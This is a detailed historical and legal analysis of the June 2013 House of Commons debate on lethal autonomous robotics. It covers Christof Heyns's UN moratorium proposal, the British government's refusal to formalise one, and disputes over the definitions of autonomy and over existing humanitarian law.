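# The June 2013 House of Commons debate on lethal autonomous robotics

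## The UN report and the British position before the debate

On 17 June 2013 the House of Commons held a half-hour debate on weapons that, once switched on, choose and attack their own targets. Nia Griffith, the Labour MP for Llanelli, asked the government to support a moratorium on them, as a United Nations expert had proposed that spring. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, answered that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, but would not commit to a formal moratorium and reserved the right to use the technology as it evolved. Hansard (2013), the official record of Parliament, contains the full exchange, and ministers referred back to it for years. In November 2014 a peer asked whether the government had a policy on such weapons, and the defence minister Lord Astor of Hever pointed to Burt's statement (UK Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*,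 2014). Two years later Earl Howe, answering for the Ministry of Defence, repeated Burt's sentences almost word for word (UK Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2016).

Griffith had secured an adjournment debate, which decides nothing about its subject. At the end of each day's main business, a government whip moves "That this House do now adjourn", an MP, usually a backbencher, uses the motion to raise a matter, and a minister replies. The MP cannot speak again after the minister, according to the UK Parliament's *Adjournment debates*. In Hansard (2021), Nigel Evans, a Deputy Speaker, cited the procedural manual *Erskine May* in describing the half hour as a "personal debate" between the MP and the minister, in which other members may intervene or speak briefly by agreement. Griffith's debate began at 22:01 and ended at 22:31, when the House agreed to adjourn, the only question before it.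 MPs did not vote on a moratorium, but the debate put a statement of government policy on the record.

### What Heyns proposed

Griffith's request came from a report to the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva by Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur and independent expert on unlawful killing. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013), dated 9 April, used the term lethal autonomous robotics (LARs) for weapon systems that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". The US Department of Defense and Human Rights Watch, an organisation that wanted such weapons banned, had both endorsed that definition.

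Heyns placed weapons on a scale of human involvement. An armed drone has a person "in the loop", because a crew member decides to fire. A LAR has nobody in the loop, although people program its goals and decide when to activate it. Supervised autonomy lies between the two, with a person who watches the machine and can override it. Heyns doubted that the supervisor could always do so in practice, because a robot may decide in nanoseconds, on information that the supervisor cannot see, which would effectively make the weapon a LAR. Heyns also distinguished autonomous systems from automatic ones. An automatic system, such as a household appliance, works in a structured and predictable setting, whereas an autonomous system can work in an open one, so its actions may be unpredictable.

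Heyns reported that no state had yet deployed a robot with full lethal autonomy, though some existing systems came close. The American Phalanx gun detects, tracks and fires on missiles and aircraft approaching a ship. Israel's Harpy finds and destroys radar emitters. Taranis, a prototype British jet-propelled combat drone, could search for and locate enemies by itself but could engage a target only when mission command authorised it.

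Governments able to build LARs were saying that they did not foresee using them. Heyns gave this little weight because aeroplanes and drones had both entered armed conflict as surveillance tools, with offensive use ruled out, until the military advantage of arming them became clear. He also argued that people know too little about a technology's risks to regulate it well before it exists, and that vested interests and an arms race may prevent regulation afterwards. Robotic weapons made this harder because they develop in small steps, from components that often have civilian uses, so there might never be an obvious moment to object. Heyns wanted states to stop before these obstacles grew.

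The report warned that states may go to war more readily if they risk no soldiers, and that total deaths could rise even if each conflict killed fewer people. When a robot kills unlawfully, it may be unclear who should be held responsible. Commanders are criminally responsible for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known of it, and they may not understand a robot's programming well enough to meet that standard. For Heyns, the overriding question was whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even when the targets are enemy fighters. If it is, no level of technical performance can justify the weapon.

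### The rules a robot would have to follow

Much of the report dealt with whether LARs could comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict. Two IHL rules come up throughout the British argument.

The rule of distinction forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks. Heyns gave the example of a robot having to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes. The robot would also have to recognise when a soldier was wounded or surrendering.

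Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, as when an army shells a crowded market to kill one sniper. No fixed formula exists for weighing the two, and a target's value changes during a conflict. Lawyers rely instead on "common sense", "good faith" and the standard of the reasonable military commander, and Heyns left open whether anyone could program a machine to apply these.

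The report presented the case for lethal autonomous robots (LARs) fairly. Heyns wrote that robots do not act out of panic or revenge, and that a robot unsure whether someone is a fighter can move closer and hold its fire until attacked, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot at once. If robots came to follow the law better than soldiers do, states might even have a duty to use them. He thought a system that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, but one that had to judge whether a man holding a piece of metal was a fighter might not. He placed the burden of proof on those who wished to deploy LARs.

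Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already required a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". An army buying a missile that homes on the heat of tank engines, for example, would have to ask whether it might also home on buses. The weakness of an Article 36 review is that it relies on the state to examine itself in good faith, and the state need not publish the result.

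### A moratorium, and what it would cover

Heyns made four recommendations to states, in paragraphs 118 to 121:

1. Place a national moratorium on LARs.
2. Declare a commitment to abide by IHL and human rights law in all activities surrounding robotic weapons, with rigorous processes to ensure compliance at every stage of development.
3. Be as transparent as possible about internal weapons reviews, disclosing at least the procedure if not the outcome.
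4. Take part in international debate, and work with a panel of experts that the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights would convene.

Under the moratorium, states were to suspend at least the "testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use" of LARs until they had agreed on an international framework. The list does not include research. Heyns had remarked earlier that the value of free scientific study is a powerful reason not to regulate research. The terms of the moratorium are in paragraph 113, although paragraph 118 refers the reader to paragraph 114, apparently by mistake.

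Heyns called for national moratoria rather than a ban. He described both the campaign for a blanket prohibition and the view that such weapons might save lives, and endorsed neither. The panel was to report within a year and propose a framework, which might have permitted some LARs, restricted others or prohibited them all. A government could therefore have accepted the moratorium without conceding that the weapons were unlawful.

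### Geneva, 30 May 2013

States discussed the report at the Human Rights Council on 30 May, the first time an international forum had discussed the subject. Wareham (2013) published a transcript in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations seeking a ban. The transcript contains statements by 19 states and three groups of states, several in UN translation.

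Only two states plainly backed the moratorium. Sierra Leone's delegate endorsed it in nearly the words of paragraph 113. Cuba's delegate also supported it, though the written version of the Cuban statement had not mentioned it. Algeria's delegate asked what further measures might follow a moratorium, and Iran's spoke well of Heyns's recommendations in general. Pakistan's delegate thought national moratoria too weak and proposed an international ban on use, modelled on the protocol prohibiting blinding laser weapons. The proposal drew on Pakistan's experience of drones, and the delegate argued that such technology is almost impossible to restrict once it is in operation.

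Other delegations wanted another forum to discuss the subject. The European Union's representative said that it did not fall squarely within the Council's work and belonged in the UN's arms control forums. The American delegate asked for a forum focused on IHL, with military and technical experts present. France and Brazil suggested the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty under which states restrict particular kinds of weapon. Brazil also supported Heyns's panel and thought the Council should keep examining the subject from its own perspective, whereas France questioned whether the panel was needed. Germany's delegate said that respect for the law, transparency and further debate were worth considering, but did not mention the moratorium.

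The United States also pointed out in its statement that some weapons in service already met the basic definition in Heyns's report. These included the ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot missile defences, which can operate in an autonomous mode under human supervision. The United States had used such systems for decades.

Chris Lomax, speaking for the United Kingdom, supported the EU statement and agreed that the Council was the wrong place to discuss these weapons. The EU representative had said that international humanitarian law governs their use. Lomax went further, saying that the UK considered existing international law "sufficient to regulate the use of such systems" and therefore had "no plans to call for or to support an international ban".

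That sentence refers to a ban, and the word "moratorium" does not appear in the British statement. The campaign group Article 36 described the position more broadly, writing in *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* that the UK supported neither a moratorium nor a prohibition and was the only state to reject the recommendation. Wareham more precisely described the UK as the only state to openly oppose a ban. Griffith brought the broader version to the Commons, where Burt's refusal of a moratorium removed any doubt about the government's position.

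### What British ministers had already promised

Burt had already taken this position on the law in March 2013, when the MP Martin Caton asked whether the Foreign Office would call for an international ban. Burt replied that existing IHL was sufficient and that the government had "no plans to call for" a ban but remained committed to the weapons' "effective control". The words "or to support" were added later, in Geneva. The campaign group Article 36 reproduced Burt's answer in *Killer Robots* (2013), its April paper on British policy.

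In a written answer of 7 March, Lord Astor, then a junior defence minister, stated that the Ministry of Defence did not fund research into fully autonomous weapon systems. He added that no planned offensive system was to be able to attack targets "without involving a human in the command decision-making process". Griffith and Burt both quoted this pledge in the debate on 17 June but stopped after "a human", leaving out where the human would be involved. Towards the end of his speech, Burt repeated the pledge and included the rest of the phrase except the word "command".

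The broader promise came on 26 March, during questions in the House of Lords. Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013) records Astor saying first that the UK had no fully autonomous weapon systems and that none yet existed anywhere. A few naval defensive systems could operate in automatic mode, he said, but naval personnel would always set the parameters. Lord West of Spithead then asked whether the government was giving up on autonomous defences against missiles and torpedoes. Astor compared an automatic system to a car's automatic transmission, which reacts to a few stimuli in the same way each time. A fully autonomous system, he said, would use artificial intelligence to make high-level decisions based on complex surroundings, and its behaviour might be impossible to predict in detail. He finished by saying that "the operation of weapons systems will always—always—be under human control".

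The written pledge covered offensive systems then in planning, while the oral pledge covered all weapons and had no end date. In the same exchange, however, Astor said only that the ministry "currently" had no intention of developing systems that operate without human intervention. He did not explain how much control a person must have, or whether setting the parameters beforehand would be enough.

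In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned systems, the Ministry of Defence described a hypothetical aircraft that would search an area for a type of target and report to a supervisor, who would authorise the attack. The ministry wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors without asking anyone. This would be "entirely legal", it added, provided that the controlling system properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other legal principles. The ministry expected such software to be expensive to test and thought distinction and proportionality would be particularly hard for a machine to satisfy. But any legal objection its lawyers had was to machines that could not yet apply the law, and better machines would resolve it. The campaign group Article 36 concluded that British doctrine was confused, and asked ministers to define the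 human control they had promised over each individual attack.

On the day of the Geneva discussion, Article 36's director, Thomas Nash, called it "meaningless and even disingenuous" to declare the existing rules sufficient when there had been no public or parliamentary debate. His comment appeared in the group's *UK out of step with international debate on killer robots* (2013). Griffith, a vice-chair of the cross-party group of MPs and peers concerned with weapons and civilian protection, raised the matter in the Commons eighteen days later.

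## What the MPs asked for and what the minister answered

Griffith had sent a copy of her speech ahead that afternoon, so Burt had discussed his answers with officials before the debate. Hansard records only two other MPs taking part. Paul Flynn, a Labour backbencher, and Tessa Munt, a Liberal Democrat whose party was in coalition with Burt's Conservatives, each intervened twice. In a 2014 parliamentary answer, Lord Astor cited Burt's statement at column 734 of the Official Report.

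### A new kind of weapon

Griffith's central claim was that a LAR would be "a fundamental change in the nature of war". Once somebody had activated a LAR, no person would decide whether to fire, whereas a drone's crew still makes that decision. She said that law and morality had always been based on the assumption that a human being would be responsible for it.

Most of the dangers she described followed from this. She raised Heyns's concerns about legal responsibility, the rules of distinction and proportionality, and governments going to war more readily. She said that soldiers who no longer chose whom to kill might feel less responsible for the deaths, and that states might use the machines outside war to eliminate supposed troublemakers anywhere in the world. She added that the robots could malfunction and that an enemy might hack or capture them.

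Heyns's report included the other dangers too, but Griffith drew firmer conclusions from it than he did. She told the House that the report proved existing legislation could not regulate LARs, whereas Heyns had written that LARs could foreseeably comply with the law in certain circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers. Griffith also left out the humanitarian arguments for robots, such as their ability to keep a digital record of their actions, which might make those actions easier to investigate than a soldier's.

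Flynn thought the gravest danger was that such weapons would perpetuate the belief that might is right. A country with sophisticated technology might win quick victories over one without it, he said, but the resentment would leave "a legacy of continuing conflict". Griffith agreed that the imbalance would be huge. Heyns had suggested that conflict could continue because the enemies of a country that puts no soldiers on the ground may attack its civilians instead. He also doubted that the technological lead would last, since other states would probably buy or build such robots and armed groups might obtain them.

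### Taranis

Griffith said that more than 70 countries were thought to have military robotics programmes, and that secrecy made it hard to know how close any of them was to a usable LAR. As a British example, she said the prototype combat drone Taranis could search for, identify and locate enemies autonomously, and defend itself against enemy aircraft "without human intervention".

Griffith's description follows Heyns closely, but leaves out the requirement that mission command authorise any attack. She also added the words "without human intervention", where Heyns had written only that the aircraft could defend itself. Taranis therefore supports a narrower point than hers, that Britain was building an aircraft meant to find a target by itself and then wait for permission to attack. This still helped her case, because the Ministry of Defence's doctrine note had described removing the need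 for permission as a small technical step.

In *New Taranis combat aircraft thunders into view*, its announcement of the prototype's unveiling, the Ministry of Defence had described the project as a test of whether Britain could develop the first "autonomous, stealth" combat drone. The ministry also promised that trained military crews on the ground would control any such aircraft that entered service. Industry and the ministry shared the £185 million cost, according to The Engineer's *Taranis test flights to inform design of future combat aircraft*.

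Taranis had not yet flown when Griffith spoke. A BAE Systems test pilot commanded its first flight, which lasted 15 minutes, on 10 August 2013. The Ministry of Defence did not disclose the flight until the following year. Burt did not mention the aircraft in his reply.

### Moratorium, treaty or ban

Griffith asked for a global moratorium on the activities on Heyns's list, from testing to use, until states had agreed on how to regulate LARs. She wanted Britain to lead the negotiations because she thought few states would hold back alone while others sought a technological advantage. She also asked for the government's position on each of Heyns's four recommendations, how ministers had evaluated them before the Geneva discussion, and whether ministers really thought existing law was sufficient.

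A moratorium would have left states free to regulate LARs or to prohibit them later. Munt wanted states to prohibit them immediately. She told Griffith that "a full ban" was the only way forward, because those who wrote humanitarian law could not have contemplated such weapons and because staying within the law required human beings to make moral decisions. Griffith called this a very valid point but did not demand a ban herself. She replied that countries first had to define LARs exactly and examine the existing law. Her press notice had carried the headline *MP calls for ban on Killer Robots* (2013), but its text asked only for international regulation to limit the weapons' development and deployment.

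Griffith offered two models for an eventual treaty. One was the protocol on blinding lasers, which states added to the CCW in 1995, before any army had deployed such weapons. It showed that governments could agree to a pre-emptive ban, but it was less useful as a guide to drafting one, because a laser built to blind people is a narrow category with an obvious purpose. Griffith acknowledged this difficulty when she said that LARs were far more complex than a chemical agent, since people could use the same know-how in many ways.

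Her other model was the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 107 states had adopted in May 2008. Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Griffith praised the convention for banning an entire category of weapon before its use became widespread, and for the way Norway had led states and campaigners towards a common goal. She was wrong about the timing, because armies had used cluster munitions for decades, notably in Laos during the Vietnam War and in southern Lebanon in 2006. The harm to civilians was a main reason for the treaty.

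The Convention on Cluster Munitions was a better precedent for how to negotiate. States in the CCW decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol. Norway and its partners worked outside the CCW and finished their treaty without the United States, Russia or China, but it did not bind those countries. Griffith did not say which route she preferred. The campaigners behind the debate knew the Norwegian route well. The director of Article 36, a campaign group that publicised the debate to journalists, had coordinated the Cluster Munition Coalition.

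### The American directive

Griffith also held up the United States as an example, saying that in November 2012 it had "committed itself to a five-year moratorium". She was referring to the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), known as Directive 3000.09. The directive does not contain the word "moratorium", and it did not commit the United States to five years of restraint.

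Under the directive, three kinds of weapon could go through the department's ordinary approval procedures:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a human operator has selected. These could use lethal force.
- Autonomous weapons under human supervision, for defending crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. These could not select people as targets.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment.

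A robot meant to choose and kill people on its own was not on this list. Its developers needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American military officer, before formal development and again before fielding. Those officials had to check the testing plans, the safeguards against loss of control, and whether commanders could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. If the military need was urgent, the deputy secretary of defense could waive every check except the legal review.

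The five-year figure comes from a clause on how long the directive would remain valid. The department had to reissue the directive, cancel it or certify it as current within five years. If officials did none of these, it would expire in November 2022, ten years after taking effect. The department could also cancel the policy before the five years were up.

Griffith probably took the idea from campaigners. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) described the directive as "in effect a moratorium" that allowed waivers and would be valid for five to ten years. In May, Human Rights Watch (2013) urged Washington to endorse Heyns's recommendations and warned that the directive might expire after five years. Heyns had written more cautiously of "a form of moratorium". Griffith borrowed that phrase in her next sentence, then correctly explained that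 the directive banned LARs "unless certain procedures are followed".

The American policy also differed from the moratorium that Heyns wanted. Officials could approve sales of autonomous weapons to other countries, and the restrictions did not depend on any international agreement. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies stressed that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human "in the loop". Two senior army officers had wrongly said in 2021 that a person had to be involved in the decision. Allen also reported that nobody in the department had tried to submit a weapon for the special review. Griffith was wrong about what the United States had promised, but for almost a decade the result looked much like what she had described. The department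 reissued the directive in January 2023, and Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the new version did not radically change the policy.

Griffith wanted the comparison to lead to a written British policy. In a Westminster Hall debate in December 2012, Kevan Jones, a Labour defence spokesman, had suggested a code for unmanned aircraft that would set out when forces could use them, who would oversee deployments, and how much automation was acceptable. The minister had refused, citing operational security. Griffith thought Astor's promises of human control could be the basis of a strong policy, but only if the government explained them.

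### Burt's case

Burt accepted Griffith's definition of LARs and agreed that they went a step beyond drones. He repeated Astor's promises and said that the government did "not possess fully autonomous weapon systems" and had "no intention of developing them". He added that nobody yet had such weapons or was likely to have them for many years, if at all, and that the Ministry of Defence's science and technology programme did not fund research into them. He said that human control over British weapons would be "an absolute guarantee of human oversight and authority" and would ensure that someone was accountable for their use. When Flynn asked about automatic weapons already in service, Burt said that the human element lay in setting their parameters.

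Burt then argued that new rules were unnecessary because states had designed humanitarian law to withstand changes in technology, and it applied to every weapon regardless of its autonomy. Griffith had said that robots "may never" be able to meet the law's requirements. "She is absolutely correct; they will not," Burt replied. He said that Britain could not develop a weapon that would breach the law, and that the same law should prevent others from developing one. He gave Munt the same answer when she asked about exports by British companies.

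Burt's words went beyond the British statement in Geneva, where Lomax had said existing law was enough to regulate LARs. The campaign group Article 36 welcomed them as a significantly stronger barrier to the weapons. *Parliamentary debate*, published by the United Nations Association's British branch (UNA-UK), quoted "will not" in its headline.

Burt also thought that the law of armed conflict already dealt with the ethical questions through its principles of discrimination, proportionality, military necessity and humanity. Griffith had asked how much human control was enough, and Burt answered that British forces would always positively identify targets as legitimate military objectives, with "an appropriate level of command authority and control". He thought the priority was to get states to obey existing rules. Britain was working with Switzerland and the International Committee of the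 Red Cross to improve compliance, and had sought to make humanitarian law central to the new arms trade treaty.

The minister partly met three of Heyns's recommendations. He said the government would join an international debate, preferably in the CCW, but not whether it would cooperate with Heyns's proposed panel. He promised to place the policy on Article 36 reviews in the House of Commons Library, which would disclose some of the procedure but not the results. He reaffirmed Britain's commitment to humanitarian law but did not mention human rights law, which Heyns considered stricter and which governs police operations and other uses of force outside armed conflict. He also did not describe any evaluation of the recommendations before Geneva.

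### What Burt refused

Burt rejected the remaining recommendation, a national moratorium. He said the government had adopted a restrictive policy and had "no plans at present" to develop LARs, "but we do not intend to formalise that in a national moratorium". He disputed Griffith's account of Geneva, saying that far fewer states supported a moratorium than she had suggested and that French and American attitudes were very similar to Britain's. He was right about the numbers, since only Sierra Leone and Cuba had plainly backed a moratorium.

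British policy was broader than the moratorium in one respect, because Burt ruled out current funding for research, which Heyns had left off his list. The main difference was that Heyns's moratorium would last until countries had agreed on a framework, whereas British ministers could change their policy whenever they chose.

Munt had put her demand for a ban to Griffith, and Burt's only answer to it was that existing law should already prevent such weapons. He did not explicitly refuse a ban that evening, although Lomax did so in Geneva. Burt also did not say what Britain would do if other states agreed to a global moratorium.

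The campaign group Article 36 complained that Burt had given no reason for rejecting a moratorium, apart from speculating about how many countries supported it. He did give a reason at the end of his speech, although he did not link it to the moratorium. He said that British policy was in some areas more restrictive than the law required, and that this was prudent. But he added that nobody could know how the technology would develop, and that it would be wrong to deny troops in difficult situations "legitimate and effective capabilities" that could help them do their work quickly and safely. The government therefore had to "reserve the right to develop and use technology as it evolves", within international law. A moratorium would have suspended that right until other states agreed on rules. Burt took the same position in a letter after the debate. According to Article 36's summary, *Letter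 from UK Government reiterates position on killer robots*, he wrote that Britain supported international discussions but would not close off the option of developing the technology.

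## Where the two sides parted: definitions, existing law and the moratorium

Burt promised that British weapons would always be under human control, then reserved the right to develop and use technology as it evolved. Whether a government could do both depends on what he counted as an autonomous weapon.

### What counts as autonomous

Burt accepted Griffith's definition of a LAR, and Flynn asked how such a weapon differed from one already in service. A peer with long naval experience had told a meeting in Parliament about a weapon that worked entirely automatically once somebody had set its parameters. According to Hansard, Burt replied that on a ship under missile attack, an operator would not need "to press the button each second" because the system would fire by itself, and that the human element lay in setting the parameters. He said that a LAR would go further than this, which nobody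 had yet done.

Human-set parameters do not separate the two kinds of weapon, because people would also set the parameters of a LAR, in what Heyns called the "wider loop". The campaign group Article 36 had already argued in April that nobody envisaged a fully autonomous weapon without some human-set parameters, so setting them could not be enough. To separate them, Burt would have had to say how narrowly the parameters must limit what the weapon may fire at, over what area and for how long.

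Lord Astor's comparison with a car's automatic transmission was more useful. It suggests that a system is automatic because it responds to a few inputs by a fixed rule, no matter who chose the settings. But a fixed rule makes only the response predictable, not the inputs. A gun that fires at anything approaching a ship fast enough will also fire at an object the crew didn't expect, if it approaches that fast.

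*The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), the UK Ministry of Defence doctrine note known as JDN 2/11, uses a far more demanding definition of autonomy. The ministry defined an automated system as one that follows pre-defined rules in response to its sensors, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. The ministry added that such a machine would in effect be self-aware and would have to understand a situation as well as a person does. It classed anything less as automated, however complex the rules. It concluded that no unmanned aircraft then in service or in development was autonomous, although companies might call theirs autonomous.

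Heyns cited JDN 2/11 to support his definition of a LAR, but the paragraphs he cited define unmanned and remotely piloted aircraft. The ministry's definition of autonomy comes two paragraphs later and is quite different from his.

The three tests give different results for two weapons that Heyns listed as already in use: Phalanx, a ship-mounted anti-missile gun, and Harpy, an Israeli weapon that finds and attacks radars.

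| Test | Phalanx in automatic mode | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Heyns: once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention | Meets the definition | Meets the definition |
| Burt: a person sets the parameters | Automatic | Automatic |
| JDN 2/11: understands intent and surroundings as a person would | Automated | Automated |

Heyns did not apply his own definition so literally, and treated both weapons as falling short of full lethal autonomy. His distinction between structured and open environments helps explain this for Phalanx, which guards one ship against fast incoming objects, many of them missiles with nobody aboard. The distinction works less well for Harpy, because the people who launch it need not know which radar it will strike or who will be nearby. But Harpy follows a simple rule, to look for radar emissions and attack the source, and by Astor's comparison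 that makes it automatic.

The American delegation in Geneva read the definition literally and said that some missile defences already in service met it. Eighteen days later, Burt told the Commons that fully autonomous weapons "are not yet in existence". He used almost the same definition as the Americans, but he excluded systems whose parameters a person had set. If he had read it as the Americans did, he could not have said that Britain had no such weapons, because British forces also used the Phalanx missile defence system.

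The ministry was not consistent either. In JDN 2/11 it described Phalanx and C-RAM, a land-based gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, as fully automated systems that had passed legal review. It argued that a person could not react in time, and that the damage C-RAM's automatic mode would prevent justified the expected harm to bystanders. Sixteen paragraphs later it called C-RAM an autonomous weapon system and observed that the legal requirement for a human in the loop was eroding. The note was a discussion document whose preface disclaims any consensus among the contributors, so it did not bind ministers, but it shows that the ministry had not settled the vocabulary on which Burt's assurance depended.

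Astor later told Lord West that a human had to authorise the release of weapons even with Phalanx, an answer included in Article 36's *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control*. This is consistent with Burt's account only if switching the gun to automatic counts as authorising every shot.

The campaign group Article 36 had proposed a stricter test in April. It wanted human control over each individual attack, with an operator who knows the target area, knows why a particular object has been identified as a target, takes a positive action to start the attack and is accountable for the result. One attack could include several target objects. Answering Flynn's question required a distinction of the sort this test makes. A crew that turns on a gun against a salvo of missiles might pass, whereas a crew that launches a Harpy to search for a radar probably would not.

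### Whether existing law forbids such weapons

Burt's case against new rules ran as follows:

1. LARs will not be able to meet the requirements of IHL.
2. States may not develop weapons that would breach IHL.
3. Existing law should therefore prevent anyone from developing LARs.

Burt had picked out Griffith's "may never" from the advance copy of her speech, so he probably chose "they will not" deliberately. That wording went further than the evidence. In paragraph 109 of his report, Heyns had said compliance was foreseeable in some circumstances. The Ministry of Defence thought some autonomous operation was "probably achievable now" where targets were easy to distinguish and little else was around. For harder settings, it expected machines to need artificial intelligence, which most estimates put five to fifteen years away.

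The campaign group Article 36 made an argument that would have supported Burt's first premise. It held that distinction and proportionality require moral judgement by someone who is free to obey the law or break it, so they cannot be solved as technical problems. It also held that the law draws its force from people choosing to obey it. If so, no robot could comply with the law, however capable it became. Burt did not make this argument, and the ministry had assumed the opposite when it wrote that an attack without human authority could be "entirely legal".

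The second premise also covers less than it appears to. The ministry's JDN 2/11 distinguishes the rules on whether a weapon and its general uses are lawful from the rules on whether an attacker may use it on a particular mission. A robot that cannot tell fighters from civilians in a city might still be lawful against warships on the open sea. The law would then limit where a commander could send it but would not stop anyone from building it. Burt could rely on the law to prevent development altogether only if robots could not be used lawfully anywhere.

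Just before saying "they will not", Burt had described the law differently, saying that the Geneva Conventions and their protocols were robust enough "to regulate the development and use of these weapon systems". If the law prohibited these weapons, there would be no lawful use to regulate. The campaign group Article 36 noted that the two statements were coherent only if "regulate" meant "prohibit", and asked the government to say which it meant. UNA-UK saw a similar conflict between "will not" and Burt's remark that Britain had "no plans at present" to develop LARs, which seemed to leave the possibility open.

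Both groups reversed the order of these remarks, which made it seem that Burt had made a firm statement and then retreated from it. He first spoke of regulation and present plans, then told Munt that the law "would prevent anyone from developing the weapon", and only later added the reservation about evolving technology. He had also hedged near the start of his speech, saying that Britain's own position on developing such weapons was clear "whether or not" the law would prevent them.

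The most charitable reading is that "will not" applied to the robots people could then foresee. Burt thought LARs were many years away, if they ever arrived. IHL would forbid any that failed to comply, but would allow one that did comply if engineers eventually built it. "No plans at present" fits this reading, as does the closing reservation, which covered only technology used "in accordance with established international law".

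On this reading, however, "they will not" means little more than "not yet", and the law is not a lasting barrier. The reading is also hard to reconcile with the promise of human control, because a robot that obeyed the law perfectly would still select its own targets. Britain could use it only by abandoning the promise or by counting the setting of parameters as control.

JDN 2/11 made the difficulty worse. The ministry expected a machine to need something like human understanding to apply distinction and proportionality in a cluttered setting, and it reserved the word "autonomous" for machines with that understanding. A pledge against autonomous weapons in this sense would rule out the machines most likely to follow the law but would not cover simpler ones. The ministry partly addressed this by adding that it had no intention of developing systems "without human intervention in the weapon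 command and control chain", though it qualified this with "currently".

Munt asked what would stop companies based in Britain from developing such weapons for export. Burt answered that the law would, and that a LAR "would not fit export criteria". This again assumed that a LAR could not comply with the law, but one that could comply in some settings might satisfy the criteria. He identified no check on development itself. The legal duty he described covered weapons that the UK "obtains or plans to acquire or develop", which does not obviously include one that a company designs for a foreign customer. An export licence controls only the sale, and the weapon may already exist by then. The most significant export restraint identified in the ministry's JDN 2/11, the Missile Technology Control Regime, covered unmanned aircraft able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whether or not they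 were autonomous. The campaign group Article 36 had asked ministers to tell companies that fully autonomous weapons were incompatible with British policy, but Burt did not offer to do so.

For the weapons Britain bought itself, Burt relied on Article 36 reviews. The legal team of the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the Ministry of Defence body that also published JDN 2/11, carried out these reviews. The lawyers deciding whether a robot could comply would therefore work for the organisation that had already described how an attack without human authority might be lawful. Human control was also, as Burt said, a policy and not a legal rule, so a weapon could pass a purely legal review and still breach that policy. The campaign group Article 36 argued that reviewers must have a working definition of sufficient human control if they were to test weapons against the policy, and asked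 the government to publish it.

### Why the government would not formalise its policy

If Britain had no LARs and did not intend to develop any, it might seem to lose nothing by accepting a moratorium. The campaign group Article 36 thought the step "straightforward", and found no argument against it in Burt's speech except his doubts that other states would support it.

On that point Burt was closer to the truth than Griffith, who had said that a large number of states pledged support in Geneva for a moratorium. In Wareham's transcript, only two of the 19 states that spoke for themselves clearly supported one, or five if Algeria, Iran and Pakistan are generously included. Pakistan also spoke for the 56 members of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, which may have made support look wider, but the group only asked whether national moratoria would be sufficient.

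When Griffith claimed that Britain alone opposed a moratorium, she confused a moratorium with the ban that Britain had rejected in Geneva. Campaigners often treated the two together. Mines Action Canada (2013), for example, described the UK as the only state opposed to "a moratorium or a ban". Burt did not correct Griffith, and said in restating her claim that the UK was the only state that "did not support" a moratorium. This was untrue, since most states had not supported one.

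Griffith made two further mistakes about Geneva. She said that every state except the UK agreed with Heyns, who, according to UN Geneva (2013), had told the Council that the subject needed an international debate. Britain objected to the forum and supported the European Union's statement, which called for debate elsewhere. Griffith also said that 24 states took part in the discussion. One can reach that figure from Wareham's list of speakers only by counting Pakistan twice, including the European Union as a state, and adding Uganda, which Wareham elsewhere names among the states that did not address LARs.

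Burt overstated his case when he called French and American attitudes "very similar" to Britain's. Neither country mentioned a moratorium, and France, like Britain, said it had no such weapons and did not intend to acquire them. But France and the United States did not rule out a ban or say that existing law was sufficient. The French delegate said that humans must keep their role in the decision to open fire, and looked ahead to "any normative work which may arise" from talks in the CCW.

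Burt's real reason for refusing a moratorium was the one he gave in closing, that the technology was unpredictable and troops needed legitimate capabilities. Other states' views would have been a weak reason, because Heyns wanted national moratoria, which a government could declare by itself, and British policy was already unilateral.

That reason conflicts with his legal argument, however. If LARs can never comply with IHL, a moratorium denies soldiers nothing they could lawfully use. It does harm only if some LARs might one day be lawful, and in that case existing law does not prevent them. Burt therefore could not fully rely on both the law to show that a moratorium was unnecessary and the needs of the troops to show that it was harmful.

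The argument from uncertainty has some force on its own, because a few governments could have prolonged Heyns's moratorium for years by delaying agreement on a framework. Heyns drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, warning that forecasts about LARs influence how much governments invest in them and so can become self-fulfilling. A government may give its industry a reason to prepare for LARs by keeping the option open. If it declared a pause, it would have to justify ending it.

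Burt might have made a better objection by citing the dispute over definitions. A formal moratorium needs a definition, and on the American reading, the one he had accepted would have covered missile defences that protected British forces. The government could have exempted supervised defensive weapons, much as the Pentagon's directive had, but it would then have had to state in writing how autonomous systems differed from automatic ones.

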